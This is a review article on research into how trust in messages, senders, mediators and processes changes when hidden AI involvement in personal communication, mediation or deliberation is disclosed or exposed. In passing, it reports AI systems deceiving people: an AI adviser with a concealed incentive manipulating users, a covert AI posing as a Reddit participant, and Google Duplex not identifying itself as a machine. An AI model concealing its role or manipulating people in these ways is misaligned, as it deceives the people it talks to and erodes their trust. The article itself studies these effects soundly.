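# What happens to trust when hidden AI involvement in human deliberation is revealed

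## What counts as hidden AI involvement, and how trust is measured

AI involvement is hidden, or covert, when an AI system shapes an exchange between people and at least one person affected does not know about it and has not agreed to it. The exchange may be a private message, a public debate or the settlement of a dispute. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made this easy because their messages can pass for a person's. Discovery can reduce trust because people learn that an AI took part, and also because they learn that somebody hid it. Much of the research does not separate these two reasons.

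Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, fall out over credit for a project. Their employer offers them a mediator, who writes to each of them for a week. The messages are patient and fair, and the two agree to share the credit. A month later, it emerges that an AI wrote every message. The agreement may still be a good one. Whom they now distrust, and how much, probably depends on whether a human mediator read the drafts before sending them, who revealed the AI's role, and whether Ben knew all along.

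### The basic terms

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines the field's central term as communication between people in which an AI writes, changes or suggests messages on someone's behalf. This includes Gmail's suggested replies and wholly generated online profiles, but not voice assistants such as Siri, because they represent nobody. Ana and Ben's case fits the definition if a human mediator sent the AI's drafts under her own name. If the employer instead set an AI to run the mediation, the AI represented no particular person, and the case is closer to research on how people deal with machines.

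Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons to form a judgement or reach a decision. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, stress that it also gives participants voice and recognition, and that an AI moderator, even an efficient one, may weaken their sense of both.

In mediation, a third party helps people in a dispute but has no power to impose an outcome. The Singapore Convention, a United Nations treaty on mediated settlements, describes the mediator as "lacking the authority to impose a solution upon the parties". Morris-Sharma, in a United Nations lecture on the treaty, contrasts this with arbitration, where the third party decides. A mediator relies entirely on the parties' willingness to listen, and so can do little after losing their trust.

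Taken strictly, the definition of covert involvement includes spell-checkers, but Hancock and colleagues think it would be absurd to require a notice of auto-correction on every message. They sort tools by, among other things, how much of the message the AI changes, how far it acts without the sender's supervision, and what goal it serves, such as making the sender look trustworthy. The troubling cases are at the far end of these scales. One of their examples is Duplex, a Google phone assistant that booked an appointment in a 2018 demonstration, said "um" as a person would, and never identified itself as a machine. Context also matters, since people expect some strategy in a business email but may feel deceived by the same polish in a letter from a partner.

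### Six roles, and who does not know

An AI can enter a deliberation or a dispute in several ways, and the people left ignorant differ from one to the next.

1. It drafts for one party. The sender knows and the recipient does not. The reverse also happens: a recipient may run the sender's messages through a tool that claims to detect emotion or lies, and then the sender is the one who does not know.
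2. It poses as a participant, as in an experiment that researchers ran on the forum site Reddit. Only the people who deployed it know. Everyone else takes it for one of their number.
3. It moderates. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) describes a system that steps into team discussions to ask for clarification, slow down hasty decisions and restore speaking turns. The organiser knows; the participants may suppose that a member of staff is at work.
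4. It summarises a group's views, as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does when it drafts statements of common ground. The members may not know what condensed their words, and neither may an official who later relies on the summary.
5. It mediates, writing to both sides itself. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), AI mediators suggested more trade-offs to the disputants than human mediators did. If nobody tells the parties, both sides are ignorant.
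6. It drafts for a human mediator. Specialists in online dispute resolution speak of technology as a "fourth party" that works alongside the mediator, for instance by analysing similar past cases or generating joint agreements. The AI may also do its work before the parties meet: *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tests a system that prepares people for mediation in a roommate conflict and writes a report for a human to check. The mediator knows, and the parties may not.

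A single system can change roles within an hour. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), a design study, argues that teams should be able to tell when an AI is summarising, translating, advising or challenging, because each calls for different attention and trust. Disclosure can therefore be incomplete. Ana and Ben might have known that software summarised their positions without knowing that it also proposed the terms.

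### What people trust, or stop trusting

Social scientists commonly define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party's actions. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) uses this definition and distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which is a belief about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Both are directed at a particular person or thing, and after the discovery Ana has six of these to reconsider.

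She may stop believing the messages. She may also think less of the mediator who sent them or the employer who arranged it all. Trust in the person or organization behind a message is called source trust. She may lose faith in the process and refuse mediation next time. She may wonder about Ben, or want to reopen the agreement because she made concessions to a person who did not exist. She may also grow wary of AI in general, even when its use isn't hidden from her.

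A finding about trust in one of these objects does not carry over to the others. Schilke and Reimann note that most research is about trust in AI itself, while theirs is about trust in the people who use it. But losing trust in one object can reduce trust in another. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants took advice from an AI agent with a concealed incentive, and some used an interface that exposed its manipulative tactics. Those with the interface rated the agent's good intentions at 3.51 on average, and those without it at 5.02. After a debriefing that revealed the incentive to everyone, trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups. Participants knew the adviser was an AI and only its motive was hidden, so the result is only a hint of how Ana might feel.

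### Questionnaires, behaviour and games

Most studies measure trust by asking people about it. Schilke and Reimann had participants judge a managing director and asked, in one item, how comfortable they would be handing him a critical task "even if I could not monitor his actions", which is close to the definition of trust. Other measures match the definition less closely. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch included the statement "I trust this process" but combined it with four others into an index of deliberative quality. One of the four is about whether the process makes it easy to find the best policy, so the index can fall while trust stays the same.

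In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues measured trust in a message separately from trust in its source. They showed 1,500 American adults four health posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Participants rated each post for accuracy, authenticity and believability, and later rated the agency for trustworthiness, expertise and transparency. Separate ratings make it possible to detect when a source loses credibility but its message does not, or the reverse.

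When researchers ask about trust matters as much as how they word the question. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, participants rated their trust in their chat partners before learning that one of them was an AI. Ratings collected at that point measure trust in an AI that has not been discovered. Participants later said whether knowing would have changed their responses, but people's guesses about how they would have behaved are weak evidence. To measure how discovery affects trust, researchers have to repeat the trust questions afterward.

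Researchers can check what people say about their trust against their behaviour, if trust drives that behaviour. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 news readers a trust questionnaire and recorded whether they checked an article's sources and whether they would subscribe. In interviews, trust was the main reason for subscribing. Source-checking depended more on interest in the topic, so it is a poor measure of trust.

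Economists prefer to measure trust by having people risk money. In the trust game, one player decides whether to hand a sum to another, who then decides how much to send back. The first player gains from handing it over only if the partner is fair, so the choice measures trust. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, ran this game and four others with real payoffs and let ChatGPT decide on behalf of some players. When people knew that ChatGPT would decide for their partner, 62% chose to trust, compared with 74% when the partner decided in person. When they could not tell whether ChatGPT or the partner was deciding, payoffs across the five games did not fall, even though participants expected others to delegate.

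Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, used a related game to measure punishment. They gave 491 people 40 tokens each, and each token spent could destroy five tokens of a stranger's 100-token bonus for a counting task. On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of people who had relied on a language model for every task. This is resentment more than distrust, since people can resent a colleague's shortcut and still rely on him. But participants also punished people who reported using no AI more harshly than people whose non-use they could observe, so they seem to have doubted the report.

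### Five conditions and two penalties

Whichever measure of trust a study uses, what it can find out depends on what it compares. The cases in the table differ only in who wrote the messages to Ana and Ben and how Ana and Ben learn this.

| Condition | What Ana and Ben know | What comparison with the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | A person wrote the messages | Starting point |
| AI never revealed | They assume that a person wrote them | The effect of the AI's wording alone |
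| AI disclosed up front | They learn of the AI before or during the mediation | The AI penalty |
| AI revealed late by its user | The mediator tells them afterwards | The concealment penalty |
| AI exposed by a third party | Someone else tells them afterwards | The added cost of getting caught |

The AI penalty is the drop in ratings, or in willingness to take part, caused by knowing that AI is involved. The term comes from Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, who surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found them less willing to join a deliberation when its description gave a task to an AI instead of a human. Researchers can isolate the penalty by comparing disclosed AI with undisclosed AI, because the AI does the same work in both. Comparing disclosed AI with no AI also captures the effect of the quality of that work, which can offset the penalty. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal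 closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people chat online with a partner. The AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when it was labeled as human.

Most measurements of the AI penalty come from label experiments, which hold content constant and vary only what people are told about its author. Long and colleagues took real posts from the CDC's Instagram account and told some participants that AI had generated them. As far as the researchers knew, it had not, so any difference in ratings came from the label. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, also varies disclosure to separate actual from perceived authorship. Even a "no AI" label calls for caution, given what Niszczota and Grützner found about self-reports. In the CDC experiment, however, messages that explicitly denied AI use scored slightly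 higher on credibility than messages that did not mention AI, though the difference could be due to chance.

The concealment penalty is the further loss of trust when AI use comes out late instead of up front. People told late end up knowing the same fact about authorship as people told up front, but they differ in when they learned it and in what they can infer from the delay about whoever kept quiet. A label experiment cannot measure this loss, because each participant only reads a message under one label and rates it. No participant first relies on a supposed human author and then finds out otherwise, and no one in the scenario has chosen to stay silent. A larger sample or a better trust scale would not help. Researchers also cannot work out the concealment penalty from the AI penalty, because someone may have no objection to AI mediators and still resent having been fooled by one.

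To measure the concealment penalty, a study must let people form their trust first, then reveal the AI, and then ask about the source. Researchers must also decide who reveals it. Long and colleagues added a group that learned of the AI only after seeing all four posts, which they call late disclosure. But participants in this group read that news reports had uncovered the AI use and that the agency had decided not to disclose it. This is third-party exposure in the table, two rows below up-front disclosure, so the comparison combines the concealment penalty with the additional loss of trust from getting caught. That additional loss may be large. In the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Schilke calls exposure by someone else "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

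Debriefings raise a different difficulty because the researchers who hid the AI also reveal it, usually with an explanation and an ethics board's backing. A participant who feels misled may blame the university and think no worse of the chat partner, while Ana can blame only her mediator and her employer.

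## Why discovery might damage trust: the main theories and what they predict

Ana could have several reasons to trust her mediator less once she learns that an AI wrote the messages. She may think machines make poor mediators, or that a mediator should do the work personally. The sympathy she valued may now seem empty. She may resent not having been told, or the news may clash with what she had assumed. Researchers have developed a theory for each of these reactions. More than one could be true of Ana, but the theories differ in when they predict a large loss of trust and when they predict none.

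### Low expectations of machines

Many people judge content by what they already believe about machines, a shortcut that communication researchers call the machine heuristic. The relevant beliefs, according to Long and colleagues, are that machines lack judgment, empathy and moral agency. Someone who holds these beliefs will mark down a good message as readily as a bad one. The shortcut can also work in an AI's favor, because some people expect a machine to be less biased on a controversial question. For example, if Ana suspects that her employer's mediators side with managers, she might welcome an AI.

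On this theory, the loss of trust comes entirely from knowing about the AI. Ana should lose the same amount of trust whether she learns of it on the first day or a month later, and it should not matter who tells her. Long and colleagues' results count against this, because participants who were told late rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower on a seven-point scale than those who knew from the start.

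It is also unclear why readers judge the author more harshly than the text. *LLM or Human?* describes a study by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not AI was used, but saw its creator as less qualified and less hard-working when it was. *The transparency dilemma*, a set of thirteen experiments published by Schilke and Reimann in 2025, also found a loss of trust beyond what a general aversion to algorithms would explain.

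People's assumptions about what the AI did may matter more than their opinion of machines. Long and colleagues cite work by Altay and Gilardi, whose participants mostly took an AI label to mean complete automation. The label's penalty disappeared when a definition explained that the AI had played a limited part, such as improving clarity or helping with a draft. Long and colleagues made a smaller change, replacing "generated by AI" with "edited by AI", and found no significant difference.

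### Legitimacy

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a broken norm. An action is legitimate when people see it as proper for its setting. Ana might find her mediator trustworthy and still object to how the mediator does the job.

The theory has two stages. Ana first notices, without effort, that mediators do not normally work this way. This prompts a slower appraisal, in which she asks whether the mediator is committed to the work or taking the easy route, and whether the messages reflect the mediator's own judgment. Doubt on either point lowers her trust. If the practice had seemed normal to her, she might never have started the appraisal, even if she would have found something to object to.

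To see what people object to, Schilke and Reimann asked 130 Americans about an acquaintance in human resources who uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. The 76 who had concerns then wrote about whether this was common practice, whether she was doing her job properly, and whether her actions were right and sincere. Their answers dealt mainly with typicality, commitment and authenticity, in that order, as the theory predicts. But the questions suggested these answers, since people who are asked about sincerity will write about sincerity. In a later experiment with 94 people, a manager who disclosed that ChatGPT had drafted a dismissal letter received less trust, and the same three perceptions statistically accounted for the loss. The researchers measured these perceptions but did not vary them, so the experiment cannot show that typicality comes first.

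The theory's boldest prediction is that the mediator should lose trust even if she tells Ana about the AI on the first day, provided that Ana expects human work. Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues (2025), in *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, found a setting where disclosure did little harm. They ran paid trust games with 1,637 people, in which one player wrote a message to persuade another to send money. Half of the writers could use predictive text. Their messages attracted about as much money as unaided ones, even when recipients knew about the AI. In the first of the two experiments, the data on money sent were four times more likely if the conditions made no difference than if they did. Perhaps nobody expects a stranger in a one-off game to write every word himself, so using AI broke no norm. If so, the result limits where the theory applies but doesn't refute it.

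### Effort and authenticity

People tend to value work by the effort they believe went into it. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) applies this to messages: recipients read a sender's use of AI as low effort and insincerity, and people who use AI writing tools find them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages in close relationships. Someone who receives an apology in the sender's own words learns that the sender cared enough to find them, and learns less if an AI wrote it. The loss of trust should therefore be largest for apologies, sympathy and reconciliation, and slight for a note about meeting times.

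Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested a more precise version of this idea. They proposed that AI help makes a message weaker evidence of the sender's character, whether the message is kind or unkind. If so, senders should seem less warm when AI helps them apologize and less cold when it helps them blame someone.

In their first experiment, 119 people imagined getting a text from a friend, John, after a community event went badly. John either apologized or blamed them, and half of the texts carried a label saying that AI had helped write parts of them. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write this way (*W*), and how likely a cold person would be (*C*). The researchers combined the two into a score:

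*W* / (*W* + *C*)

A score of 0.5 means the message gives no clue to John's character. The apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. The score for blame rose from 0.39 to 0.50, though that change could be due to chance.

A second experiment had 280 people rate John's warmth on a seven-point scale. The label lowered his rating from 5.59 to 4.76 when he gave thanks and from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologized. When he bragged or cast blame, his rating rose slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance. A blanket dislike of AI should have lowered all four ratings. But the label lowered ratings of John's competence whatever he wrote, so some general penalty remains.

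Participants also explained why they thought John had used AI. About half of the reasons (73 of 145) were that he needed help finding the words. Laziness was mentioned 11 times and bad character was mentioned nine times. So people may discount an AI-assisted apology without thinking the sender was lazy or insincere.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a wider range of texts, from encyclopedia entries to a letter to a friend in hospital. The 261 Japanese participants rated each text's fictitious author, were told that AI had written or edited some percentage of the text, and rated the author again. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell, most steeply for social and interpersonal writing.

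In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), however, most participants took another person's use of AI as a sign of effort. One woman who discovered that her mother had consulted an AI about how to talk to her said she had almost wanted to cry because her mother was trying so hard. All of the interviewees used AI for such advice themselves, which may have made them lenient. The mother had also put in extra effort, while a mediator who forwards an AI's drafts may have put in less. The theory can explain both cases if trust depends on whether the AI seems to add to a person's effort or replace it. But then researchers have to measure perceived effort separately, or the theory will fit any result.

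### Deception

Ana can also infer from the silence that the mediator probably expected an objection to the AI and hid it to avoid one. This reflects on the mediator's honesty more than on her skill, so Ana's view of the mediator's integrity should fall furthest. Up-front disclosure should prevent this loss. Exposure by a third party should cause the greatest loss, because the mediator might never have admitted using the AI, whereas a voluntary admission gives at least some evidence of honesty. *The transparency dilemma* found that exposure reduces trust more than disclosure does.

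Evidence from a related kind of deceit, manipulation by an AI adviser, fits the prediction about integrity. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, when an interface exposed the manipulation, ratings of the adviser's ethics were 0.85 standard deviations lower than without the interface, and ratings of its ability were 0.52 lower.

In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) varied both what a company said about its use of AI and whether it used AI. In their study, 401 Americans imagined buying health insurance from a company that said it either did or did not use AI. They then read that they had fallen ill, that the insurer had paid less than they expected, and whether AI had calculated the payment. On a seven-point scale, attitudes toward the insurer averaged 3.39 when it truthfully said it used no AI, 2.49 when it used AI openly, and 2.12 when it used AI after denying it. Feelings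 of betrayal rose in the same order and statistically accounted for part of the harm from the false denial.

These numbers support a pure deception theory less well than they first appear to. Using AI openly lowered attitudes by 0.90, and lying about it lowered them by only another 0.37. The researchers did not test that second difference, but their published standard deviations put it at about two standard errors, which is borderline for statistical significance. An insurer that falsely boasted of using AI scored 2.44, no worse than the one that used it openly. If people punished lying as such, the boastful insurer should have scored lower. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla suggest that people expect companies to exaggerate their AI but suspect something sinister when a company hides it. The insurer that hid its AI also lied outright, and a mediator who merely says nothing about using AI might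 fare better.

### What happens after a lie

If deception is the cause, the damage should also last. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tested this in *Promises and lies* by separating a selfish act from a lie about it. In their experiment, 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a trust game. In each round, a player could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, which tripled it to $18. The researchers had scripted the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that. Half of the players also received handwritten notes before the first two rounds, falsely promising to return $12. Before the third round, the partner sent a promise to return $9 from then on, an apology, both, or neither.

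Players whose partner had been selfish but had not lied came to trust him again once he behaved well, while deceived players recovered only some of their trust. Among players who got neither a promise nor an apology, deceived players were 36 percentage points less willing to pass than undeceived players by the sixth round in the researchers' model, and 37 points less willing in the long run. The promise made undeceived players 58 points more likely to pass in the third round, but its effect was 51 points smaller for deceived players. In the long run, the promise made no difference even to undeceived players, because the partner's good behavior alone had restored their trust. The apology had no significant effect on recovery in either group.

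The long-run figure is an extrapolation from seven rounds between strangers. The lies also persuaded more people to pass their money early on, so deceived players tended to earn less in those rounds, and some of their lasting distrust may be a reaction to losing money. The biggest gap for Ana's case is that every player was treated selfishly. No group was lied to but treated well, as Ana was if the AI's settlement was fair. In another respect, the experiment may understate the harm, because players saw what the partner would have returned even when they kept their money, whereas Ana will never see her mediator behave better if she refuses further mediation.

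Later work suggests that apologies help somewhat more than Schweitzer and colleagues found. They point out that the apology they tested offered no explanation or compensation and did not mention the lies. Tomlinson (2012), in *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust*, also used a trust game and found that apologies and promises interact, so testing an apology alone may miss part of its effect.

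The kind of offense also matters. In *Removing the shadow of suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), people assessed a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her previous job. An apology worked better than a denial when she was accused of incompetence, and a denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. Gao and Yan (2022), in *Verbal or Written?*, add that written apologies repair integrity violations better than spoken ones, while spoken apologies are better for failures of competence. So an apology may be enough if Ana believes the mediator forgot to mention the AI. It will probably do less if she believes the mediator hid it on purpose, and a denial is no use once somebody has proof.

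The theories also make different predictions about how easily trust recovers. If Ana distrusts only machines, her trust should return when the mediator goes back to writing the messages herself, but if Ana feels deceived, it should return less easily.

### Violated expectations

Ana assumed, probably without thinking about it, that a person was writing to her. According to expectancy violations theory, people can react well or badly to departures from what they expected. Long and colleagues note that people could even give credit to a message that is better than they expect from an AI. Ana's loss of trust should depend on how firmly she had assumed a human author, and such losses should shrink as AI use becomes normal. Schilke and Reimann expect the legitimacy penalty to shrink too, because routine practices stop seeming odd.

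Some evidence supports this. Nakano and colleagues found that participants who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it and sometimes appreciated it. In *The transparency dilemma*, a favorable attitude to technology reduced the loss of trust but did not remove it. Both findings come from comparing different people at one time, and those who know AI well may differ from others in many ways. Comparisons between countries or between years would be better evidence. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that AI use is already widespread in Denmark, but that the disclosure experiments it reviews used American, Dutch and British samples.

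Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla argue that when everyone expects companies to use AI, people find it harder to think of an innocent reason for hiding it. The loss of trust from AI use itself could then shrink while the loss from concealment grows. An experiment that compared only exposed AI use with no AI use would combine the two effects and might show no change over time.

### Telling the theories apart

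All five theories allow for a loss of trust when Ana assumes that a person wrote to her and then learns otherwise, so finding such a loss does not favor any one of them. Only the deception theory predicts no loss after up-front disclosure, which makes that condition a better test of it. Late admission by the mediator is the most useful of the five conditions, because only the deception and expectation theories clearly predict a further loss in that case. Comparing late admission with third-party exposure then helps to separate the effect of deception from that of surprise, since the news is equally unexpected in both cases.

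The theories of low expectations, legitimacy and authenticity make much the same predictions across all five conditions. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary something else, such as whether the message is an apology or an accusation, or whether people in that setting expect the work to be done by a human. The table shows what each theory predicts on its own, though in practice the effects they describe may add up.

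| Theory | AI disclosed up front, compared with AI never revealed | AI admitted late, compared with disclosed up front | AI exposed by a third party, compared with admitted late | Result that would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low expectations of machines | Loss | No further loss | No further loss | The same AI message costs more trust when people learn of the AI later |
| Legitimacy | Loss where people expect human work | No further loss, unless silence breaks a norm of its own | No further loss, with the same exception | Honest disclosure costs nothing where people expect human work |
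| Effort and authenticity | Loss for thanks, apologies and sympathy; little for blame or routine notes | No further loss | No further loss | Apologies lose no more than routine notes |
| Deception | No loss | Further loss, mainly in perceived honesty | Further loss | Late admission costs no more than up-front disclosure |
| Violated expectations | Small loss, or a gain if the AI does better than expected | Further loss if people had assumed a human author | No further loss | People who already expected AI lose as much trust as people who did not |

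## Experiments on AI in messages and bargaining between two people

Researchers have studied the use of AI between two people in live chats, in replies to personal troubles and in games for money. In most of these experiments, the AI does well as long as nobody notices it, but it loses some or all of its advantage when people suspect AI is involved or see a label. This gives people who use AI a reason not to disclose it.

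### While nobody notices

Even simple AI changes how two people see each other. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), 219 pairs of online workers discussed a policy issue in a chat app. The app offered some of them, chosen at random, ready-made answers ("smart replies") suggested by Google's software. Nobody could see which of their partner's messages came from the software. Smart replies made up about 14% of messages, and having them available increased messages per minute by about 10%. The more smart replies a person sent, the more cooperative that person seemed and the closer their partner felt to them.

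Access to smart replies was random, but participants chose whether to use them, and friendly people might have used them more. The researchers therefore compared people whose partners had access with people whose partners did not, and estimated the effect of use from the difference. This estimate is causal, provided that access changed the ratings only through the messages people sent.

The most likely explanation is friendlier wording. When people's partners sent more smart replies, the messages they wrote themselves also became more positive. In another experiment, with 291 pairs, the app suggested only positive replies, only negative ones, Google's usual ones, or none. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive suggestions or Google's did.

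More capable AI can do this with harder material. For *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complicated situation in their lives, such as a coworker who kept leaving a lottery machine uncleared. Either Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, or another participant then wrote a reply, and the researchers kept the replies similar in length. The 456 people who rated their reply scored how heard it made them feel on a seven-point scale. AI replies averaged 5.74 and human replies 5.17, according to *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course that reanalyzes the study's open data.

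Outside raters found that the AI kept to emotional support, while people offered more practical advice. The human writers had no special training, so a professional mediator might have matched or beaten the AI.

### What a label or a suspicion does

Yin and colleagues also told each person whether a human or an AI had written the reply, and sometimes this was false. People who believed a human had replied rated how heard they felt at 5.81 on average, and people who believed an AI had replied rated it at 5.13. The AI label therefore lowered ratings slightly more than the AI's better wording raised them. Wakslak said in a University of Southern California news release (USC, 2024) that the two effects "essentially cancel each other out".

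The label had about the same effect whether a person or an AI had written the reply, so the effects of label and author can be added. The totals are roughly 6.1 for an AI reply labeled as human, 5.4 for an AI reply labeled as AI, and 5.5 for a human reply labeled as human. The AI therefore came out clearly ahead only when its authorship was concealed. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* likewise describes people as feeling equally heard by either when the labels were accurate.

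The AI label had its largest effect on how people felt about the responder, lowering a combined rating of closeness, connection and trust by 0.93 points. It lowered ratings of the reply's accuracy by 0.32 points. The drop was smaller among people who already liked AI.

Later work has confirmed the pattern. In the chat study by Kleinert and colleagues, the AI created more closeness than people did only when it was labeled as human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a replication in which an AI wrote every reply and the researchers assigned the labels at random. Readers found the replies more empathetic when they thought a person had written them. But in an experiment covered in PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, the labels made no significant difference to persuasion.

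In the earliest experiments, believing that AI was involved lowered trust only in some settings. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in a paper also titled *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked Americans to rate ten profiles of hosts on Airbnb, a site where people rent out their homes. Hosts had written every profile, but the researchers told half of the participants that an AI system had generated them all and showed them a video of the supposed system. Of the 527 people recruited, 389 passed the quality checks. Average trust in the hosts was 66.64 out of 100 in both groups.

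The result changed when the researchers told new participants that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the rest. The more these participants suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. Each step up a six-point scale of suspicion was associated with a 2.5-point drop in trust for profiles that had received high trust ratings in earlier research, and a drop of less than one point for those that had received low ratings.

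In a further experiment, the researchers labeled five of ten profiles as generated, choosing ones that other readers had thought sounded like AI so that the labels would be believable. Relative to the human-sounding profiles, these scored 4.4 points lower on trust than they did in a control group that believed hosts had written everything. People distrusted AI-written profiles when they believed that AI had written some profiles and people had written others, which the researchers named the Replicant Effect after the artificial people in the film *Blade Runner*. One participant called generated profiles handy but a bit lazy, and added, "Which makes me question what else they'll be lazy about."

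This fits the idea that people object to AI where it departs from normal practice. If every host uses the same system, a generated profile is normal, and readers can infer nothing from it about the individual host. But people in more recent experiments have marked down AI even when they saw just one message. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, had 647 Americans imagine receiving an email, and those who read that AI had generated it thought much worse of the sender than those who read that the sender had written it. The difference may arise because the imaginary lodging site supplied its AI to all hosts, while the sender of an email chooses to use AI, and the recipient may take that choice personally.

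Zhu and Molnar describe a study by Glikson and Asscher on apologies, which matter in disputes. People found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the sender had used AI. The effect was weaker when the AI had only translated the text or corrected its grammar. Lim and colleagues found much the same when a fictitious company apologized for a data breach with help from ChatGPT.

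Most of this evidence comes from imagined situations. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and relationships, finds more mixed results in studies where people actually chat. In Hohenstein and colleagues' chats, the more people thought their partner had used smart replies, the less cooperative and more domineering they judged that partner to be, even after the researchers controlled for actual use. But the researchers did not randomly assign suspicion, and a partner who seemed cold may have aroused suspicion for that reason. Earlier work that Hohenstein and colleagues cite also found that when a conversation goes badly, people shift some of the blame from their partner to the AI, so knowing about the AI could even protect the partner in a quarrel.

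### ChatGPT as a stand-in in five games

Dvorak and colleagues had 2,905 people play five games for money. When ChatGPT decided for a player, that player still received the winnings, so anyone who treated the AI badly took money from a person.

In some groups, chance determined whether ChatGPT took over, and in others the player chose whether to delegate. The partner usually made two decisions, one to apply if a person was deciding on the other side and one to apply if ChatGPT was. When delegation was hidden, the partner made a single decision without knowing whether the other side was a person or ChatGPT.

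The trust game is one of the five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the stag hunt, players earn the most if both cooperate, and a player who cooperates alone earns the least. In the coordination game, players earn more if they pick the same planet from a list of five. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of ten points, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything.

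| Decision | When a person decides for the partner | When ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: players who trust | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: points returned after being trusted, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: players who cooperate | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: players who cooperate | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: players who pick the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
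| Ultimatum game: points offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: smallest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. Most are modest, and the largest is in trust.

To see how distrust costs both players, suppose that Ana and Ben play the trust game with five points each. Ana can give up two of hers, which the experimenters triple to six for Ben, and Ben then returns some number *r*. If Ana trusts him, they end up with:

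Ana: 5 − 2 + *r* = 3 + *r*

Ben: 5 + 6 − *r* = 11 − *r*

If Ben returns three points, Ana finishes with six and Ben with eight. If Ana refuses, each keeps five. Her trust adds four points to the total, and she gains whenever Ben returns more than two.

People in the experiment returned 2.55 points on average, so if Ana trusts Ben, she can expect 5.55 points and he can expect 8.45. If she trusts him 74% of the time, as players did with a human partner, she averages about 5.41 points and he averages 7.55. If she learns that ChatGPT is deciding for him and trusts only 62% of the time, she averages 5.34 and he averages 7.14. Both lose, but Ben loses about six times as much, even though he may have used the AI only for convenience.

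This calculation assumes that ChatGPT returns as much as a person would. It returned less, so people had reason not to trust it with their money. Distrust was a mistake in the stag hunt, where ChatGPT always cooperated and anyone who didn't cooperate earned five points instead of eight.

When asked about their reasons, players rated the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people. They also cared less about an equal outcome when the AI decided, even though a person would still receive the money. If this carries over to disputes, Ana might concede less to Ben once she knows an AI negotiates for him, even if she doesn't suspect him of anything.

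An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), estimated that these reactions reduced expected payoffs by 6%, ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game. This estimate covers only the effect of how people treated a partner's AI. When ChatGPT's own decisions were included, average payoffs rose in several of the games, because it cooperated readily and made generous offers.

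When delegation was hidden, this reaction disappeared, even though players expected others to delegate. On the researchers' index of behavior that raises payoffs, people scored 0.69 when they knew a human was deciding, 0.65 when they knew it was ChatGPT, and 0.71 when they could not tell. People who are unsure seem to treat their partner as they would a human, at least in a single game where the partner sends no messages.

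Players delegated slightly more of their decisions when delegation was hidden (41%) than when it was open (38%), and they rated hidden delegation as slightly more appropriate. Concealment was not their only reason to delegate, since players who made their own decisions had to write a short justification for each one.

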